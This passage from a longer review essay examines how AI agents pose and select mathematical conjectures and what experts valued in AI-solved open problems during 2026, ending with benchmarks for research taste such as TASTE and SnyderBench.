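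Neither Gangloff nor Mishra and colleagues asked research mathematicians for their opinions. In 2024, *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* proposed asking experts to recall a time when they had called a geometry theorem interesting, explain why, and describe their favourite theorems with at least five adjectives. Gangloff reports that Quaresma and Graziani's 2026 survey of experts on geometric theorems identified six dimensions of interest: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or teaching relevance. The length of the chain beneath a theorem may partly indicate its conceptual depth, but Gangloff's features have no good equivalent for surprise or beauty. A language model may assign a low probability to the wording of a theorem even when the result would surprise nobody.

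## How AI agents pose conjectures and select among them

A program that poses its own conjectures must first generate statements worth judging. Current systems use agents, which are language models that can search the literature or run code and decide what to do next. An agent typically reads some papers, proposes candidates, looks for counterexamples, checks whether the candidates are already known, and recommends one. Other models often criticise the candidates along the way.

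Simple tests can eliminate most candidate conjectures. Das describes a 2024 project in which Chuharski and colleagues had language models write conjectures about a class of groups, along with code to test each one. The models produced 792 conjectures, but only about 420 were distinct, and the tests found counterexamples to all but 40 of those. Such tests can't help decide which of the 40 deserves a mathematician's time.

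### From a seed paper to a conjecture

New theorems often change one part of an older theorem, for instance by weakening a hypothesis or moving to a new setting. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) has an agent record these changes in a Theorem Evolution Graph. Each node is a theorem, split into its setting, hypotheses and conclusion, with a note of its source. An edge from one theorem to another means that the second builds on the first. The agent labels the edge with what changed and what new idea the change required. For example, an edge from Roth's theorem to Szemerédi's could record that the hypothesis stayed the same, the conclusion grew from three-term progressions to progressions of every length, and the proof needed the regularity lemma.

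The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, starts from one published paper, the seed. It has an hour and a budget of $7 to recommend one new conjecture, and works roughly as follows:

1. It records the seed paper's main theorems, then follows references back to earlier results and citations forward to later ones. It can't open a new paper until it has recorded what it took from the last one, or why it took nothing.
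2. When a chain of changes suggests a further step, it writes down a candidate conjecture and links it to the theorems and edges that suggested it.
3. It checks the candidate against examples and special cases, often by running code.
4. It searches the literature for the candidate. If someone has already proved it, the agent adds that theorem to the graph and looks for a step beyond it. If someone has already posed it as an open problem, the agent drops it.
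5. It chooses one candidate, asks a separate copy of Claude that sees only the statement whether the wording is clear, and writes a case for working on it.

The instructions say that a conjecture is interesting if settling it "would teach something" by connecting to or advancing known work. The graph doesn't measure this, so the final choice depends on Claude's judgment.

In the experiments, referee agents then criticised each recommended conjecture. They searched for counterexamples, earlier results and short proofs, and considered a conjecture fatally flawed if it was a routine variation that would teach little. A different model checked every serious objection. The judges saw the findings, but the agent that recommended the conjecture could not revise it in response.

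### Wythoff Nim

Kambhamettu and colleagues illustrate the method with Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing tokens from two piles. A player can take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. With piles of 1 and 2, every move lets the opponent win on the next turn, so the player to move loses. The next losing positions are 3 and 5, 4 and 7, and 6 and 10. The nth losing position has piles of nφ and nφ² tokens, each rounded down, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618.

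In the seed paper, Hu, Sleator and Tsin change the rules by declaring finitely many positions to be wins or losses. They prove that in the long run the losing positions still follow the original pattern, shifted by whole numbers.

The researchers gave this paper to the graph-building agent and to an unconstrained agent, which had the same model, tools and budget but no prescribed way of working. Both agents investigated whether the theorem extends to m-Wythoff Nim, a family of games in which a player taking from both piles can take different numbers from each, provided they differ by less than m. Both ran simulations and found that whole-number shifts don't work in those games. The unconstrained agent then returned to the ordinary game, tested 406 ways of changing a rectangle of positions, and conjectured a refinement of the original theorem.

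The graph-building agent recorded the failure and kept reading. Two citation steps from the seed, it found a 2009 paper by Urban Larsson that handles a special family of changes to m-Wythoff Nim by adding fractional shifts before rounding. For example, adding 1/2 to nφ turns the sequence 1, 3, 4, 6 into 2, 3, 5, 6, which no whole-number shift can do.

The graph now contained one theorem about all finite changes to a single game and another about some changes to a whole family of games. The agent found a formula for the shifts that reproduced Larsson's results and worked for the random changes it tested. It conjectured that the formula works for every finite change to every game in the family, with few exceptions, whose number grows no faster than a logarithm. Both agents had thought of this generalisation, but only one worked out how to repair it after the first version failed.

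### Comparing the two agents

Each agent proposed one conjecture for each of 30 seed papers. Three language-model judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared the two conjectures for each paper in both orders. An overall preference counted only if the judge chose the same conjecture both times. The table gives the graph-building agent's share of the preferences, leaving out ties.

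| Criterion | Preferred the graph-building agent's conjecture |
|---|---|
| Overall | 63% |
| Significance | 66% |
| Ambition | 64% |
| Insight | 63% |
| Novelty | 58% |
| Clarity | 46% |
| Plausibility | 32% |

Overall, the judges preferred the graph-building agent's conjecture 50 times and the unconstrained agent's 29 times, with 11 ties. This preference would be statistically significant (p = 0.02) if the 90 verdicts were independent, but three judges reading the same pair of conjectures are likely to agree for the same reasons. When Kambhamettu and colleagues treated each paper as one observation, the graph-building agent's share was still 63 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 47 to 79 per cent and the preference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). The differences in the conjectures' significance and plausibility also fell just short of statistical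 significance (p = 0.07 for both).

A mathematician who had written 12 of the seed papers compared the conjectures for those papers without knowing which agent had produced them, and preferred the graph-building agent's in 8 cases. This agrees with the earlier evidence, but coin tosses would favor that agent in 8 or more of the 12 cases about one time in five.

The gain in ambition and the loss in plausibility are probably linked. A conjecture about every game in a family would be more significant if true than one about a single game, but there are more ways for it to be false. The unconstrained agents also started computing earlier, which may have led them towards claims they could check. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that rewarding provability alone could produce routine consequences, while rewarding ambition alone could produce implausible claims.

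They also tried to find out which part of the method helped:

- The choice of papers made little difference. When both agents built graphs, the judges were almost evenly split between conjectures based on the papers each original agent had opened.
- Building a graph may have helped. With the same papers available, the judges preferred a new graph-building agent to an unconstrained one by 25 to 18, and the original graph-building agent by 29 to 16. Neither difference was significant.
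- Theorems from other papers also seemed useful. On nine seed papers, the judges preferred conjectures from the full graph to those from a graph of the seed's theorems alone by 11 to 4, and rated them more novel and insightful.
- The evidence for the edges is weakest. The full graph beat the same theorems without edges by only 6 to 4, with 8 ties, though the judges found its conjectures more ambitious.

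The descriptions on the edges may also help agents avoid mistakes. The referee judged none of the nine conjectures from full graphs false, compared with four of the 18 from graphs without descriptions. Half of the graphs without descriptions also had randomly placed edges. But even if the type of graph made no difference, all four false conjectures would come from graphs without descriptions about one time in six.

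None of the conjectures has been proved, and the experiments measured preferences rather than what mathematicians later learned from the conjectures. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours extensions of known theorems and may miss links between distant subjects, which many mathematicians consider a mark of depth.

### Conjectures with part of a proof

*MECA* describes a system that develops each conjecture together with part of a proof or refutation. For each partial argument, called a mechanism, the system records what the argument requires, what it establishes, and what remains to be shown before it can be used.

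The worked example comes from optimisation, where an algorithm moves from one point to the next by solving a small problem that depends on a function called a kernel. Suppose we swap the kernel for another with similar curvature. If the first kernel's curvature is at least μ and the two curvatures differ by at most ε, the distance between the new points the two versions reach is at most ε/μ times the length of the second version's step. With μ = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 5 per cent of the step. But the argument works only if both new points stay in the region where these bounds on curvature hold, and nobody has shown that they do. The system records this as a gap. A second mechanism might fill it, perhaps by showing that short enough steps can't leave the region.

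The system begins with published papers or a broad open problem, and rejects ideas that restate a known result, follow directly from one, or superficially change a parameter. It then fixes the central object and the permitted assumptions, so later agents can't change them to make the problem easier. One agent proposes mechanisms and revises the conjecture, while critics check the statement and the arguments separately. Another agent judges how much the arguments establish when taken together. If they establish little, the search continues. If they seem to settle the whole conjecture, the system removes it from the open problems and sends it for verification. The system keeps conjectures whose mechanisms make real progress but leave one to three precise gaps.

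This resembles Gowers's advice to find out why the known methods fail. A mathematician who receives such a conjecture has somewhere to start. But the system requires existing arguments to make partial progress on a problem, so it could reject one that needs an entirely new approach, and the need for such an approach is what attracted Gowers to R(k).

The researchers tested MECA in two ways. First, they compared how well MECA and a simpler method could reconstruct the conclusions of published papers from other sources. Success would show that the agents can reach results that people thought worth publishing, though the researchers had chosen the sources with those results in mind. Second, they had MECA produce 100 problems, which they submitted to a blinded assessment and gave to automated provers to prove or refute. They conclude that the problems are worthwhile and still challenging for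 current provers, but a prover's failure to settle a problem is evidence only that the problem is difficult.

### Twenty "major" conjectures

Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, looked for problems whose solutions could reorganise a whole field, a quality they called "high problem taste". GPT Pro proposed 20 candidates and scored each out of 10 for how fundamental, novel and potentially significant it was. A script translated the candidates into Lean, which checked whether each statement was well formed and whether a theorem already in Mathlib or an automatic tactic could prove it. All 20 were well formed, and neither method proved any of them.

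However, the Lean statements contain almost none of the mathematics. The candidate with the highest total score is about random constraint problems, where many variables must be given values that satisfy randomly chosen conditions. It attributes several sudden changes, such as the disappearance of solutions, to a single operator. In Lean, this becomes a claim that any object with properties labelled "C013.object_class", "C013.proxy_object" and so on also has the relation labelled "C013.relation". The statement doesn't give these labels any meaning, so it is unsurprising that Mathlib had no theorem to prove it.

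Two of the other candidates were titled "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List". GPT Pro gave both 2 out of 10 on every criterion, though they passed the same Lean checks as the rest. Its scores were therefore more informative than the formal checks, but GPT Pro was rating its own proposals, and no outside mathematicians took part in the evaluation.

### A question about neural networks

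In *Moonshine*, Chen and Jiang (2026) built an agent of the same name to generate conjectures. It produced a much more precise one by asking an old question in a new setting. The Jacobian determinant of a map describes how the map stretches or flips a tiny region around each point. If it is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map is reversible as a whole if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that the counterexample of July 2026 refutes this in every dimension above two, while the two-dimensional case remains open.

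In June, before the counterexample appeared, Moonshine posed a similar question about simple neural networks. These networks take in n numbers, pass them through N hidden units, and output n numbers. Each hidden unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the inputs, then maps the result t to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Moonshine's Neural Jacobian Conjecture is that if such a network has a positive Jacobian determinant everywhere, no two inputs give the same output.

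This is false for maps in general. The map that sends (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has determinant e^(2x), which is always positive, but adding 2π to y gives the same output.

The conjecture is easy to prove when N = n, because every stage of the network is then reversible. Moonshine also found two proofs for N = n + 1, one with GPT-5.5-pro and one with DeepSeek-V4-pro. In this case the output stage ignores only one direction, so if two inputs gave the same output, their hidden values would differ only along that direction. A certain quantity would then have to return to its starting value between the two sets of hidden values, but the positive determinant means it must either rise or fall the whole way. With more hidden units, the output stage ignores at least a plane of directions, so this argument doesn't apply and the conjecture remains open.

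The proved cases are weak evidence for the rest. A sufficiently wide network can approximate the map above and its derivatives as closely as we like on any bounded region. Within that region, the network will also have a positive determinant and send different inputs to the same output. The conjecture can be true only if every such network has a zero or negative determinant somewhere outside the region. The question is still clear, has a known obstacle, and could be fruitful even if the answer is no. So far the case for its importance comes from Chen and Jiang, who report no work on it by anyone else.

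### The Birch test

Das judges HypothesiX, the program that produced the false conjecture about twin primes, by the Birch test, a standard proposed by the mathematician Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI must, without human intervention, make a discovery that includes a concrete mathematical structure and is important enough to "spark new research".

HypothesiX used GPT-5 to generate 78 conjectures about primes. Das had asked for a "simple yet non-trivial" inequality between the number of primes and the number of twin primes. In response, the program defined a new function, a total that depends on a number Q, used it to limit the number of twin prime pairs, and conjectured several of its properties. Das proved some of them, including that replacing Q with a suitable multiple never makes the total larger. For primes up to 31, for example, the total is 4 when Q = 6 and 3 when Q = 30.

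The prompt specified the type of statement and the two quantities to compare, which is a large part of choosing a question. Das nevertheless argues that the prompt named only a topic, so the discovery was automatic. The new function is a concrete structure. Das argues that it could spark research by leading to new methods for studying primes, but the work described so far is Das's own.

*Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes a larger project that produced 665 problems in differential geometry. Human checkers found that many were unknown to experts and had research value, but the researchers called the problems "not so exciting" and noted that none resembled the Poincaré conjecture.

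None of these evaluations tested whether other mathematicians took up the conjectures. Graffiti has the stronger record here, since mathematicians wrote dozens of papers about its conjectures. But that record took years to build, and the other systems are new.

### Problems that the laboratories' models chose

The largest AI companies have mostly reported solutions to problems people had already posed. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presents results on questions that had been open for at least a decade. In October OpenAI released results on another 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and published its prompts for only ten of the results. The 372 are therefore the problems on which the model made progress, rather than those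 it judged most worthwhile.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which a model had more freedom. An employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the employee told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, 30 looked for other ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper.

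Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, though it did not prove the hypothesis itself. The previous record was 41.6 per cent. The copies also searched for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new, and proved it again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then validated the paper, and two outside experts examined it. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that this was further evidence that AI could do interesting research rather than only solve specific problems given to it.

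Claude chose its methods and recognized that a failed attempt had produced something valuable, but a person chose the original target. Mathematicians had been raising the percentage for decades and already knew that a higher one would matter. After the first 650 ideas failed, a person also judged that the problem was worth a second attempt. Anthropic says that Claude was sceptical about making progress, and that the employee's encouragement, such as "keep going", seems to have helped.

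## What experts valued in the problems AI has solved

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several hundred open mathematical questions. Specialists, some of whom had spent years on the same problems, commented on the answers, often within days. Their comments are good evidence of what makes an answer valuable. They are weaker evidence of whether models can choose good questions, because people had posed nearly all of the ones settled.

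### The unit distance problem

Suppose we can put n points anywhere in the plane and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives about 6n, because most points have 12 others at distance 1. Four of these are five steps away along a grid line, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids give larger multiples of n, but these grow very slowly. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, he conjectured that for any power of n above the first, such as n^1.01, the number of pairs is below that power once n is large enough.

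Mathematicians generally believed him until 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The model used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper that also gave a streamlined human version. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced in July that he was joining OpenAI, called the construction "intimidating".

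The result also led to more mathematics. Within weeks people had substantially improved the counterexample, and four mathematicians used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures. The conjecture was that if you add or multiply pairs of numbers from any large set, either the different sums or the different products must be nearly as numerous as possible. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 sums (counting a number plus itself) but 42 products, while the first ten powers of 2, starting from 1, have only 19 products but 55 sums. The four mathematicians found large sets of real numbers with fewer sums and fewer products than the conjecture allows, though it remains open for whole numbers.

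### Why Erdős's problems fell first

Erdős scattered his problems over more than a thousand papers and many letters. He often offered prizes, from $10 to thousands of dollars, which roughly rank the problems by a mix of how important and how difficult he considered them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website. Where Erdős was unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. He hoped that modern methods would resolve the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

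AI companies realised that they could use the list as a benchmark. In Quanta Magazine's account, Erdős's problems suited language models mainly because most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have been more accessible to models than other fields. The problems also vary widely in difficulty and importance, so even a fairly weak model could solve some. Gowers had written in an earlier post, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, that if a problem has an easy argument that people have missed, perhaps because few looked, a model will probably find it.

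The early results fit this explanation. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used Gemini to go through 700 conjectures marked as open, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, at a few hundred dollars each. These results show that AI could solve some of the listed problems, but not that those problems were important. The unit distance problem was both famous and hard, which is why its solution drew so much more praise.

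Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore". He still expects many, perhaps most, good mathematicians to use AI. But part of what he valued in these problems evidently depended on them being hard for everyone.

### Ten results in August

For its August release, OpenAI chose problems ranging from sphere packing to quantum games. The tokens needed to find the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, not counting failed attempts. An OpenAI researcher said the company had tried other major problems without success. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not disclose the number of failures or the prompts.

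One result was the first known example of a group that is not sofic. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as we like, and nobody had known whether every group is sofic. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) describes this question as one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory, judging by talks he had attended.

Another of the ten problems extends the one about acquaintances and strangers from two kinds of relationship to k. The problem is to find how many people a group can have without any three sharing the same relationship. Doubling the number of people for each new kind gives 256 people for eight kinds. A better method starts with five people, for whom two kinds are enough, and multiplies the number by 5 for every two kinds added, which gives 625 people for eight kinds. Both numbers grow exponentially with k,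 and many people thought no faster growth was possible. OpenAI's model proved that the true number grows faster than any exponential. Gowers had once looked for a construction that would show this, and he hadn't necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

The computer scientist Henry Yuen had also worked on the problem about quantum games. In these games, two players who share quantum particles but can't communicate answer a referee's questions. If they can't always win one round, their chance of winning n simultaneous rounds should shrink exponentially. In 2016 Yuen proved that it shrinks at least at a polynomial rate, which is much slower. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he says that the new proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy, using techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew between them. He found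 the model's summary of its reasoning "interesting but opaque". In a longer extract in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen adds that even after checking the calculations, he still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried this approach.

Levent Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's model Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day, and the two models found essentially the same argument for only one of them. Anthropic's model could evidently have solved these five earlier if someone had asked. Picking problems that AI could solve was therefore part of OpenAI's achievement, though OpenAI may have done it simply by trying many problems and seeing which ones its model solved.

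### Gowers on what models are good at

In a post a few days after the August release, Gowers noted that most of the famous problems models had solved, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures, called for an example or counterexample. But he doubted that models were especially good at statements of the form "there exists". Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that there exists a number beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes also has this form, yet nobody would call it an example.

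Gowers's explanation was that models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many failed attempts. This helps with some ways of finding an example, such as testing standard objects one after another or choosing one at random. Other ways require a sense of whether an approach is making progress. For instance, a mathematician may make a guess, work out why it fails and adjust it, perhaps many times. Gowers calls this sense a "nose" and thought models did not yet have it to the same degree as people. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it would often claim to have reduced the question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times with no obvious progress.

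He suggested two reasons why the skill might be slow to develop. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models have few examples of good and bad directions to learn from. A model that can search quickly also has less need to abandon bad directions early. However, he expected models to keep improving and thought they might well acquire the skill within a year or two.

The pattern in the headline results did not last. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results (21 per cent) in OpenAI's October release as counterexamples, and the most celebrated results of the autumn were theorems. The explanation has held up better, since experts still describe many of the new proofs as unexpected combinations of known methods. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, likewise divides the year's advances into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques.

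Gowers also said he would change his mind if a model produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That problem is about large sets of points with no three in a line in a certain finite geometry. The mathematicians who solved it used a method completely unlike anything he had considered, and a flurry of work followed as people learned what the method could do.

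### How the October problems were chosen and ranked

The October release contained 722 papers. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI presented 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had received. The company withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, but does not explain how the company chose the problems.

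AI models produced the only overall ranking of the solved problems' importance. According to Leech and colleagues, 90 of these problems were on the models' list of the "top 500" open problems. This is 18 per cent of the list, but we can't compare it with the solving model's overall success rate without knowing how many of the 500 it tried. A model can also rank open problems well using only information about which ones mathematicians talk about, much as Gangloff's judge benefited from familiarity with the canon. By contrast, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems sorted into levels of significance on the advice of mathematicians, mainly its editorial board.

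Specialists' reactions are a partial check on the AI ranking. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected them within three days of the release. Xiaolei Wu looked through the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in his field. Henry Wilton listed three problems he cared about a lot and said there were at least ten more. These contributors chose to write in, so they may have had stronger feelings than most, but they had no reason to exaggerate the importance of problems that a company had just solved before they could.

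Roman Sauer gave the most specific praise. A favourite trick of his is to replace a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the subject Furstenberg used to prove Szemerédi's theorem. The model used this trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. Hardy and Tao would both recognise their merit, because they connect different subjects and show that an existing idea applies more widely than its inventor knew.

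### The zero-free strip

The most admired result of the release was about the zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of the plane between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and therefore, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

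As a result, the number of primes up to x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, this is 10^21, or about 5 per cent of the primes in that range. The full hypothesis would lower this bound to roughly x^(1/2), or 10^12. Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result, whose implications he calls "staggering".

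Experts were less impressed by the originality of the ideas. Mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn described this one as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. His verdict suggests a gap in how people judge problems, since few would have chosen the strip as a target when they thought it was no easier than the whole problem.

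The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human would have received "an instant Fields Medal" for one of the October proofs. But a Fields Medal also recognises a person who will go on to explain the work and build on it. Other people did this for the proof about the strip. Number theorists including Radziwiłł and Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, worked through it and had begun to understand it within two weeks.

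### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was obviously worth proving, so taste mattered in choosing how to prove it. Alpöge described those choices in his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right analogous setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

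The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a version of the hypothesis for polynomials. A non-zero polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeated ones. If we can build one that vanishes ten times at every point we want to count, there can be at most 100 such points. Checking for repeated zeros involves derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts, using √X lifts to count primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge singled out this step as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

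Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses how much the result depended on Alpöge's guidance over several months, and notes that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it. The two accounts are compatible, since Alpöge chose the target and the general approach, while Claude seems to have made at least one choice inside the proof that an expert found inspired. The evidence is the recollection of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. A full record of the exchanges would make it stronger.

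Specialists still wanted an explanation. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's estimate of 250,000 pages for the proof's length was a joke. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he later put it at about 60,000 pages and guessed that most of them were unnecessary. Pagel finds the truth of the hypothesis almost the least interesting part. She is more excited by the new links between subjects that are almost certainly somewhere in the code.

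### Using up good problems

In September Tao compared good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are mining. He warns, in a passage Willison reproduces, that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. This gives mathematicians a reason not to share promising directions, and such secrecy would reverse centuries of open science.

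Open problems are useful to mathematicians even before they are solved. Wilton says they give the community structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. Yuen spent a couple of years of graduate school working on quantum games, learned much of his mathematics that way, and discovered that he could solve hard problems. If a model had given him a correct answer in his first week, he would have missed that training.

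One reply is that good answers raise new questions. The counterexample on unit distances led to the work on sums and products. Outside researchers have already written a follow-up to the zero-free strip, and Alpöge's timeline of his proof begins with a method OpenAI announced on the day of the October release. This is a good reply to the fear that mathematics will run out of things to prove, but a weaker one to Tao's worry about time, since models can work on the new questions just as quickly.

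Another reply is that people can digest the proofs afterwards. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems in his spare time, uses ideas from language models to write simpler and more general proofs. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes three further results from late October as "raw research data" and says it has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that students planning a contest at Caltech changed its aim from solving open problems to finding new proofs of old results.

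So far, people have digested only a few of the results, starting with the most important. Wilton expects the proofs he cares about to take months to check and absorb. Daniel Litt, who called the August results "a big deal", accepts that powerful mathematics will contain parts people can understand, but he thinks it plausible that nobody will do the work of understanding them.

### Who chose the questions

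Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI selected the August and October problems from questions that mathematicians had already asked. The experts' praise is therefore strong evidence that models can give valuable answers to such questions, but not evidence of taste in choosing them, since a company that tries thousands of problems doesn't need to know in advance which attempts will succeed.

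Models did make choices within their proofs, such as bringing algebraic number theory to a problem about points in the plane. Those choices require something like Gowers's nose, but trial and error works better for them than for choosing a question, because a proof checker eventually shows whether they worked. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be.

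In August, for example, OpenAI's model answered the question of whether every group is sofic. Group theorists had been asking it for years, and it was worth asking because the concept of a sofic group, which Mikhail Gromov introduced in 1999, had proved useful.

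## How taste in problem selection can be tested

A full test of taste needs a choice recorded in advance, a later outcome, and a way to judge that outcome's value. First Proof, which tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, does not attempt this. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) say they have no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Researchers in other fields have attempted more, mostly by measuring something simpler than taste.

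| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Whether a model predicts experts' preferences | Good ideas that experts undervalue |
| Blind choice between pairs | Whether judges prefer a model's ideas to a person's | Whether the ideas lead anywhere |
| Forecasts of citation or use | Whether a model can tell what others will take up | Good work that nobody notices |
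| Yield for a fixed budget | How much the chosen problems produce | Value that appears after the test ends |

### Predicting which proposals experts prefer

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can predict researchers' preferences in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart. For each pair, the model must identify which proposal that researcher preferred.

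Before discussion, the researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent after discussion, counting only confident judgments, and 77 per cent on the final benchmark. Anthropic explains that because human judgment is the only available ground truth, the team looked for cases where people agree. But this removes the close calls that mathematicians usually face when choosing between two serious open problems.

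The 19 models scored between 41 and 60 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but if all 19 had guessed independently, the best score would have been at least that high about half the time. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real ability.

As with the ratings of contest problems, a model can agree with researchers more often than they agree with one another. If each researcher matches the group's shared view with probability q and errs independently, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.77 when q is about 0.87. A model that always predicted the shared view would match about 87 per cent of the labels.

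One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts one person's judgments. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement also estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

The models had faults that would also matter in mathematics. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favored proposals that closely answered the research question, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a research question.

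The method transfers to mathematics better than the scores do. The team used recordings of the discussions to trace 17 per cent of disagreements to misreading and 21 per cent to different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Mathematicians comparing open problems would have both kinds of disagreement. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may never settle differences over how to weigh importance and tractability. Even a perfect score would show only that a model shares the experts' opinions, including blind spots such as the zero-free strip.

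### Blind comparison of research questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had models propose studies of their own. Their test, SnyderBench, takes its name from the political economist Jim Snyder. They showed 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, then asked each model 15 times for a study of cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They answered two questions:

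- Which design would answer its own question more convincingly?
- Which study would teach us more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answers yet?

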